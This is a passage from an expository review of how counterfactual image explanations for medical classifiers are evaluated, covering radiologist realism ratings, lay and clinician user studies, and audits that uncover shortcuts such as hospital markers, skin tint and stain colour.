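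Neither test required the doctors to work out what the classifier relied on. The results support the claims that the generated photographs look real and that the selected ones show recognisable signs of the target class. Ilanchezian and colleagues also suggest using such images to show patients how good or poor blood sugar control would affect their eyes. Such an image would be a prediction about the patient, and testing it would require later photographs of the same eyes.

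### Mammograms with the lesion removed

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, asked radiologists to rate images rather than pick out the generated ones. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms. Given an abnormal mammogram, the model replaces the contents of the box that marks the lesion and leaves the rest unchanged. The generated images were meant as extra training examples for classifiers that detect breast cancer. No classifier guides the edit, and they chose not to compare a classifier's predictions before and after it, so the ratings are evidence of how realistic the images are, not of how well they explain a classifier's predictions.

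A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 of these counterfactuals and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 5, both kinds often scored only 2 or 3 for realism, with the counterfactuals slightly lower. Most ratings of how healthy the tissue in the box looked were 3 or 4, with the real mammograms again scoring somewhat higher.

A rating study needs real images for comparison. The radiologist complained of low contrast, unrealistic-looking soft tissue and cropped breasts, all faults of the original dataset. Without the low scores for the 30 real mammograms, readers of the study might have blamed the generator for these faults.

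Six other radiologists then rated a separate set of 100 counterfactual images. Each radiologist rated 40, so every image received two or three ratings. The ratings fell as the edited region grew, which makes sense because with a larger box the model has to generate more tissue from less of the original image.

### What realism ratings leave out

Participants in the retina test compared each counterfactual with photographs of other people's eyes, so they couldn't judge whether it was accurate for the patient. A real photograph of someone else's diseased eye would also pass this test.

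Realism ratings also can't show whether the classifier relied on the features that changed. As in the earlier tests of DVCE, the robust classifier strongly influenced the images. With the standard classifier's gradient alone, the lesions added to healthy retinas were hardly noticeable. The lesions that doctors found convincing therefore depended partly on this second classifier, which was less accurate than the standard one (74% against 81%, averaged over the two classes).

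The same problem affects features that are missing from the images. Some signs of advanced retinopathy, such as bleeding into the gel that fills the eye, never appeared in the counterfactuals. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that the classifier may not use these signs. But the training data contained few examples of them, so the diffusion model may have been unable to generate them. Asking doctors whether the images look real wouldn't tell an auditor which explanation is right.

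### Radiology residents and four kinds of explanation

*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes the tool CheXplain. Its designers included counterfactuals because physicians said they often compare normal and abnormal chest X-rays to reach a decision.

Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) adapted their earlier method, progressive exaggeration, to chest X-rays in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*. They added training losses that preserve the shape of the anatomy and devices such as pacemakers. They point out that a saliency map can highlight the same lower part of the lung for fluid around the lungs and for fluid inside them, so it doesn't show which one the classifier has found.

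The version published in 2023 includes an experiment with radiology residents, doctors training to become radiologists. It compared no explanation, a saliency map, images from a CycleGAN, and the group's own counterfactuals. The residents rated how well they understood the classifier's decision, whether the explanation justified it, the quality of the images, whether the images still showed the same patient, and how helpful the explanation was overall. Only the group's counterfactuals significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation.

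The CycleGAN images are a useful control because, as Singla and colleagues note, such methods translate between normal and abnormal X-rays independently of the classifier. If these images had improved the ratings as much, the residents might only have liked seeing a healthy and a diseased version side by side. One method beat the baseline significantly and the other didn't, but that isn't enough to show that the two methods differ from each other. The ratings measure how well the residents felt they understood the classifier, whereas a test of actual understanding would ask them to predict its answers.

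### GANterfactual and lay readers

In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict the answers of a pneumonia classifier. They wanted to explain the classifier to people without medical training. Their method extends CycleGAN. One generator turns normal X-rays into pneumonia X-rays, and another does the reverse. Each should leave an X-ray unchanged if it already belongs to the target class.

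To bring in the classifier, Mertes and colleagues add a penalty based on its output C, which consists of the probabilities of "normal" and "pneumonia":

average of ‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + average of ‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖²

Here x is a normal X-ray and y is one with pneumonia. If G translates a normal X-ray and the classifier gives the result a 30% probability of "normal" and 70% of "pneumonia", the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Adding this penalty raised the flip rate on 2,972 test X-rays from 37.8% to 94.7%. The changes to the image are strong because the penalty disappears only when the classifier is completely certain. Mertes and colleagues chose this to help lay readers, and they think experts might find the changes exaggerated.

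The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 118, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each participant saw either counterfactuals or explanations from one of two saliency methods, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME highlights the patches of the image that most supported the decision, while LRP traces the decision back through the network to produce a heat map. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or the highlighted version.

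Participants saw 12 X-rays, six that the classifier had classified correctly and six that it had got wrong. For each X-ray, they gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's answer, and then learned its actual answer. Afterwards they described what they thought the classifier paid attention to and filled in questionnaires. The table shows the advantage of the counterfactual group as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

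| Measure | Advantage over LRP | Advantage over LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's answers | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it pays attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the system | 0.58 | not significant |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

The advantage in the first row is very large, but the task favoured counterfactuals. Participants saw the explanation before they predicted the classifier's output, and a counterfactual always moves towards the class that the classifier did not choose. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier must have chosen "pneumonia", and if they become cloudier, it must have chosen "normal". Participants could learn this rule from the feedback after each X-ray and apply it without knowing how the classifier would treat a new image. The saliency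 maps did not reveal the output in this way. In a stricter test, participants would predict the classifier's output for new X-rays without an explanation on display.

The written descriptions are better evidence because nobody could answer that question just by watching the slider. Participants in the saliency groups often named places, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits, while those who saw counterfactuals more often mentioned that the lungs were cloudy or clear. This fits the earlier point that a heat map marks a location without showing what matters there.

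But Mertes and colleagues awarded points for mentioning cloudiness because the dataset defines its pneumonia class by cloudiness. If the classifier had partly used a shortcut, participants who noticed only the shortcut would have scored zero. The researchers also acknowledge that the task suits counterfactuals, because cloudiness is a matter of texture and can occur in the same places that look clear in healthy lungs.

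The study did not show that counterfactuals help people diagnose pneumonia. Participants gave their own diagnoses, but the paper doesn't report how many were correct. The last row of the table shows only how confident participants felt.

### Trust in wrong predictions

Participants in the GANterfactual study were told what the classifier had decided but not the patient's actual diagnosis, so they had no direct way of knowing that half of its answers were wrong. Those who saw counterfactuals still trusted it more than those who saw LRP heat maps. Mertes and colleagues suspect that the LIME group's trust was unjustified, because that group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did but was much worse at predicting its answers. The counterfactual group's trust may also have been unjustified, since its members could predict the classifier's answers without knowing whether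 those answers were correct.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues tested latent shift by showing two radiologists 240 positive predictions about chest X-rays, half of them false. The radiologists rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale, using either traditional saliency maps or latent shift animations. Average confidence was higher with the animations than with the saliency maps, by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points for false ones (p = 0.57).

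An explanation that exposed mistakes would have lowered confidence in the false predictions. Both increases are also small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about one point. If both radiologists rated every prediction, each average is based on 240 ratings, which fits the reported p-values. The two increases differ by 0.11 points, with a standard error of about 0.09, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The study therefore doesn't establish whether latent shift helps radiologists tell right predictions from wrong ones.

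Studies of other kinds of AI assistance suggest that wrong AI answers can mislead doctors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about textual and visual explanations. It found that 88% agreed it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis, but half trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation methods combined. Ankolekar (2026) cites a mammography study in which wrong AI suggestions biased radiologists of all experience levels towards the wrong diagnosis. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used a dermatology tool that explained its reasoning in words. Persuasive but wrong answers had some effect on doctors, but much less than on lay people.

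*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the way a persuasive explanation can lead people to trust wrong advice. Counterfactual images may be especially prone to this. Suppose a classifier wrongly finds pneumonia in a healthy patient. The generator makes the lungs slightly clearer, and the original looks cloudy by comparison, so the reader may see a disease that isn't there.

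An explanation can also make people doubt a mistaken prediction. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied lay people reading radiology reports. In some tasks, the readers' own judgment and the AI's prediction were both wrong, but seeing the AI's explanation moved readers to the right answer. A counterfactual might have the same effect if it changed something obviously irrelevant, such as a hospital marker. This is less likely if the generator has made the mistake look like a plausible disease.

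### Satisfaction and accuracy

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence*, a news report from November 2026, described a study based on clinical scenarios. Physicians and people standing in for patients both valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual reasoning. This matters to a hospital that wants patients to feel properly informed, but it doesn't show that the stand-ins understood the AI better or that anyone reached a more accurate diagnosis.

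People can also make better decisions without feeling that they understand more. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Participants' decisions improved when they were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. They did not report understanding the system any better, so a questionnaire about understanding would have missed the improvement.

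Questions about helpfulness can also mislead when they measure agreement with the AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists a skin lesion study in which participants estimated how much examples and counterexamples had helped them classify the images "in accordance with the AI". If the AI is wrong, an explanation that is very helpful by this standard leads people to the wrong diagnosis.

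### Can an explanation justify a single decision?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) rejects using current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. Its main example is a heat map over a chest X-ray with pneumonia. The highlighted area contains cloudy lung, but also part of the heart's outline and perhaps some texture produced by the scanner. The map doesn't show which of these the classifier used, so the doctor has to guess, and people tend to assume it used whatever they would have used themselves.

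They add that explanation methods are approximations that can fail, usually with no indication of how reliable they are in a given case. A doctor who can't tell whether an explanation is right has little reason to use it to check the diagnosis. They recommend testing the classifier thoroughly on data from inside and outside the hospital where it was developed, and they caution against requiring explanations. They still consider explanations useful to developers and auditors looking for faults in a system as a whole.

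Supporters of counterfactuals can answer part of this criticism. A counterfactual shows how the highlighted area would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer, something Ghassemi and colleagues find missing from heat maps. Anyone who can run the classifier can also confirm that its answer changes. But the generator may have introduced some of the visible changes.

The objection about justification is harder to answer, because a counterfactual shows what would have changed the classifier's decision whether or not that decision was right. In the GANterfactual study, participants saw counterfactuals for the six X-rays that the classifier got wrong and the six it got right. A counterfactual can expose a bad reason for a diagnosis. But when the change looks medically sensible, the doctor learns only that the classifier may be using the right kind of evidence, and still doesn't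 know whether it read this patient's scan correctly.

Testing the classifier thoroughly doesn't settle individual cases either. The pneumonia classifier in the GANterfactual study was right about 91.7% of its test images, but a doctor can't tell from that figure whether it is right about the X-ray on the screen. The approach that worked in Wang's account uses test results from cases that resemble the current one. No comparable experiment has shown that adding a counterfactual image makes doctors' diagnoses more accurate.

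## Finding shortcuts in medical classifiers with counterfactuals

In an audit, a counterfactual doesn't have to justify a diagnosis. It only has to suggest what to test. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, developed a procedure for this, which later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). An audit of this kind has four steps:

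1. A generator makes counterfactuals for many images, with one version on each side of the decision boundary, such as "benign" and "malignant".
2. Medical experts compare the two versions without knowing which is which, and write down every difference they notice.
3. The auditors count the answers and form a hypothesis, such as "pinker skin makes this classifier more likely to return 'malignant'".
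4. They change that feature alone in real images, or compare real scans with and without it, and check whether the classifier's output moves as predicted.

The proof that a classifier uses a shortcut comes from the fourth step, the test on real images. Experts may correctly describe a difference in hundreds of images even though the generator added it and the classifier never responded to it. The test avoids this problem because it doesn't use the generator.

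The most direct test is to change the feature on the patient. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, describes how investigators applied gentian violet, an ink for surgical markings, to skin and compared a skin cancer system's output before and after. The system, which had approval for the European market, relied partly on the ink. When auditors can't change a feature on its own, they can compare groups of real scans, which is how researchers found that classifiers for collapsed lungs rely on chest drains. This is weaker evidence, because patients with a drain may also differ from other patients in age, illness or hospital.

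### COVID-19 and the markers on the X-ray

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited the kind of classifier that many groups built early in the pandemic. Several of those groups had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and the rest from another, so any difference between the two sources, medical or not, predicted the diagnosis.

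To reproduce this situation, the researchers combined 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital, none showing COVID-19, with 408 images that others had collected, mainly from scientific publications. About three quarters of the 408 showed COVID-19. A classifier trained on this collection had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources, but only 0.76 on images from other hospitals, where guessing would give 0.5. A classifier trained on the images from other hospitals had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from that collection and 0.70 on the first collection. Nine other network designs showed similar drops.

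To find out how the sources differed, DeGrave and colleagues trained CycleGANs to turn COVID-19 X-rays into negative ones and the reverse. The GANs made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed the markers that label the left or right side of the body, and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. But the CycleGANs learned from the images alone, without the classifier. The classifier did give most of the altered images the opposite label. This suggests that the edits included much of what it used, but doesn't show which edits mattered.

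The researchers therefore swapped the side markers between a real positive and a real negative X-ray. In the negative image, the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. In the positive image, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and almost none of these swaps had as large an effect. The marker influenced the classifier but didn't change the predicted class of either image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised the log-odds, by about 6.5. Both effects appeared again in a random sample of X-rays.

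The researchers cropped every X-ray to its central 75%, which removed the text markers, a known shortcut. They then retrained the classifier, but its performance at other hospitals did not improve. They suspect that it had other shortcuts available, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the overall brightness.

Better data helped more. The researchers built a third collection in which positive and negative X-rays came from the same hospitals over the same period. Although it had only about a twentieth as many images as the second collection, a classifier trained on it reached an AUC of 0.80 on the first collection, up from 0.70 (p = 0.016). Heat maps still highlighted some features outside the lungs.

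Good results at a second hospital don't rule out shortcuts either. Men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both original collections, and the networks could easily learn to recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. A classifier that used sex as a clue would have kept that advantage in the external test. For other shortcuts, the link with COVID-19 reverses between hospitals. In the first collection, 40% of the X-rays from the negative source were front-to-back views, compared with 26% from the source of the COVID-19 images. In the second, the figures were 5% for the negative source and 58% for the COVID-19 source.

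### Five skin cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

For their audit of skin cancer classifiers, DeGrave and colleagues trained each generator together with the classifier it was meant to explain, whereas the CycleGANs had shown how two collections of images differed. The five classifiers distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes: two came from academic work, two from smartphone apps, and one was modelled on the winner of a public competition. The team tested each classifier on ordinary photographs and on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, so they needed ten generators.

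The generators used progressive exaggeration, with the training changed to discourage edits that don't affect the classifier. The dermatologists compared a "benign" and a "malignant" counterfactual of the same image rather than comparing either with the original. If the generator smooths the skin in every image it produces, both versions will be smooth, so the dermatologists won't mistake the smoothing for a difference that matters to the classifier.

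The researchers first removed counterfactuals that missed the target class or had visible artefacts. Two dermatologists then independently judged thousands of the remaining images in random order. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

The most frequent difference for every classifier was the darkness of the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, as a doctor would. ModelDerm, an academic classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, did the opposite on dermoscopic images. The dermatologists also found differences in the surrounding skin, including brown spots, hair, texture and an overall pink tint. Some of these had opposite effects on different classifiers.

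The pink tint was one of the few features that a program could change without altering anything else. The researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. As the counterfactuals had suggested, DeepDerm gave pinker images more benign predictions, and the app Scanoma gave them more malignant ones. A different lamp or camera setting could therefore change the result for the same lesion.

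This test also showed that how often experts mention a feature is a poor guide to how much it affects a classifier's output. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for the competition-style classifier, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's output changed the most in the colour test, dropping by 0.17. Experts may mention a feature often because it is easy to see or easy for the generator to change.

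Most of the other features were never tested this way, because no existing technique could reliably add, say, an irregular pigment pattern without changing the rest of the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues consider their modified training sufficient to show that each difference matters to the classifier, but the colour test cannot support so strong a claim for hair or brown spots.

Some of the changes are also ambiguous. On ordinary photographs, darker skin around the lesion was associated with a "malignant" prediction for all five classifiers, most strongly for the competition-style one, whose training images showed only light skin. The counterfactuals couldn't show whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone or to poor lighting. Either would be a concern, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. The audit may also miss patterns that only a classifier can detect, because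 it relies on what dermatologists can see and name.

### MoPaDi and the colour of tissue stains

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue before examining them under a microscope, and the colours vary between hospitals. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem with a diffusion method called MoPaDi in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*. Kelly and colleagues later used MoPaDi as a comparison for their brain and skin images.

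Their main case was a classifier for microsatellite instability, a pattern of mutations in some bowel tumours that doctors normally detect with a molecular test. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on tissue from 105 patients in an outside collection. The classifier gives one answer per patient, but a whole slide is far too large to edit, so MoPaDi edits the five small tiles that contributed most to that answer.

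Three pathologists compared 52 original tiles with their counterfactuals. As the tiles moved towards "unstable", glands lost their structure, solid areas of tumour became more prominent and mucus increased, all of which earlier research had linked to this type of tumour. But the colours of many tiles changed too, in ways that suggested differences between hospitals.

To separate colour from structure, Žigutytė and colleagues made two hybrids of each pair, one with the original structure and new colours, and one with the new structure and original colours. They then divided the change in score between colour and structure by averaging the effect of each over the two possible orders of changing them, as in the earlier example of the mouth and the lipstick.

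Over 108 patients, the median score rose by 8.9 when MoPaDi moved tiles towards "unstable". The median contribution was 7.4 from structure and 1.1 from colour, so the suspicion that staining was the main cause was wrong for these edits. The researchers acknowledge that the colour-transfer program may not separate colour perfectly from structure. A more important limit is that the hybrids still contain generated changes, so they show why MoPaDi's edits worked but not how the classifier would respond if two hospitals stained the same tissue differently. Recolouring real slides, as in the skin audit, would test that more directly.

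The edits also shifted the predictions of three other classifiers, built on different pathology models, towards the target class, so they are less likely to be adversarial. They could still reflect a shortcut, because all three classifiers learned from the same patients as the original and could have learned the same shortcut.

Features that stay unchanged in a counterfactual can also be informative. In a separate test on lung cancer, some tiles kept clear signs of squamous cell carcinoma after the classifier had relabelled them as adenocarcinoma, another type of tumour. A pathologist would expect those signs to disappear. Removing them evidently wasn't necessary to change the classifier's label, and this is true even if the generator was unable to remove them.

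### Planted shortcuts and RadCF

Researchers auditing an existing classifier don't know in advance which shortcuts it learned, so they also plant a shortcut in training data and check whether their method finds it. Two methods from 2024 use diffusion models to address shortcuts in medical imaging. FastDiME can remove or add a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker, to test how the classifier's prediction changes. DeCoDEx uses a separate detector for medical devices so that the generator can change the signs of disease while leaving the device in place.

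In their training data, Xing and colleagues deliberately linked fluid around the lungs to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They trained classifiers to detect the fluid with the link set at ten different strengths. In the most biased training set, 81% of the back-to-front X-rays showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back ones. Their generator, RadCF, then produced a version of each test X-ray as if taken from the other direction, a change that should not affect whether fluid is present.

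This changed the classifier's answer for 11% of the X-rays when the link was weakest, and the share rose with the strength of the link to 47%. Simple alterations that left the direction alone, such as mirroring or slight colour changes, showed no such trend. The trend is better evidence than any single percentage because RadCF sometimes alters the fluid by mistake, and a change in the classifier's answer would then be correct. Such mistakes would affect all ten classifiers, so they can't easily explain why the more biased ones changed their answers more often.

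Xing and colleagues say that standard accuracy measures would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. That range is noticeable, but someone with only one classifier couldn't tell from an AUC of 0.72 that the direction of the X-ray was the cause.

They then tried to repair the classifiers by adding X-rays with the direction reversed to the training data. For comparison, they tried duplicating the rare combinations, such as front-to-back X-rays with fluid, and ordinary alterations such as cropping and rotation. These are the results for the strongest link:

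| Training data | AUC on real X-rays (higher is better) | AUC on reversed X-rays (higher) | Answers changed by reversing (lower) | Difference in AUC between the two directions, real X-rays (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased set alone | 0.703 | 0.531 | 59.3% | 0.084 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 0.734 | 0.581 | 46.8% | 0.030 |
| Ordinary alterations added | 0.714 | 0.528 | 65.5% | 0.036 |
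| Counterfactuals added | 0.712 | 0.683 | 11.5% | 0.071 |

The repair clearly succeeded when judged by the generated images, but it raised the AUC on real X-rays by only 0.009, much less than the AUC varied between training runs. Duplicating rare combinations did slightly better than the repair in both columns that use real images.

The score of 0.703 on real X-rays almost certainly comes from images without the planted link, because the direction alone would give an AUC of about 0.96 in data like the most biased training set. A classifier that no longer relied on the direction should have improved noticeably on such images. The researchers did not test the repaired classifiers on another hospital's data, so the experiment doesn't show that the repair would help new patients.

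Using the same generator to repair the classifier and to check the repair also risks circularity, because the classifier may only have learned to handle that generator's images. According to the appendix, one version of RadCF made the training images and another did the checking, but the main text names the checking version for both. Even two versions of one method may produce images with similar quirks.

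The planted shortcut was also easy to edit. RadCF reversed the direction of an X-ray 99.6% of the time, according to a separate classifier, but its success rate was 65.9% for fluid and 72.9% for medical devices in a Brazilian dataset. Xing and colleagues show X-rays with the devices removed, but they didn't test whether a classifier relied on the devices. Anyone using RadCF to look for a drain or pacemaker shortcut would have to allow for the devices it fails to remove.

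### Shortcut or unknown sign of disease?

A hospital marker is obviously a shortcut, but it is less clear whether the brown spots in the skin audit are. They can indicate age or years of sun exposure, and sun exposure increases the risk of melanoma. Yet no established guideline uses spots on the surrounding skin to diagnose a lesion. Hair and skin texture are similar cases, since both can reveal which part of the body the photograph shows.

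The question is even harder when doctors have no known signs to compare with. In Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to photographs of the front of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays, and asked a panel of experts to interpret the features it found. Some of the classifiers detected ordinary signs of disease. Others had surprised researchers by predicting risk factors for heart disease from the retina, or a patient's race from a chest X-ray. DeGrave notes a similar puzzle about classifiers that recognise a patient's sex from the retina. A later study measured several features by hand and found a few that differ between the sexes, but these explained only part of the classifiers' accuracy, and the classifiers may not use them.

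Experts can't distinguish a shortcut from a new sign of disease by judging whether the feature makes medical sense. Both would fail the "causability" test of Innani and colleagues, because neither fits established medical knowledge.

A counterfactual can suggest a specific feature that might explain a classifier's unexplained ability, such as "more brown spots around the lesion", which people can then look for and measure. If changing only the spots in real photographs also changes the classifier's output, the classifier uses them. Neither the counterfactual nor this test shows whether the spots give a doctor any information about the lesion.

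Answering that takes data on patients whose diagnosis is known from an independent test, such as a biopsy. Suppose a study includes 1,000 older people, 600 of them with spots, and 1,000 younger people, 200 of them with spots. In each age group, melanoma is equally common in people with and without spots, at 20% in the older group and 5% in the younger. Then 130 of the 800 people with spots have melanoma (16%), compared with 120 of the 1,200 without (10%). The spots predict melanoma in the whole group only because they indicate age, so a doctor who already knows a patient's age would learn nothing more about the risk of melanoma from them.

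If people with spots still had more melanoma than others of the same age, skin type and sun exposure, the spots might be a useful sign. The next study would have to look for the same difference in new patients at other hospitals, with different cameras. Success at one other hospital wouldn't be enough, as the link between sex and COVID-19 showed. More counterfactuals from the original classifier wouldn't help, because they would reflect the same training data.
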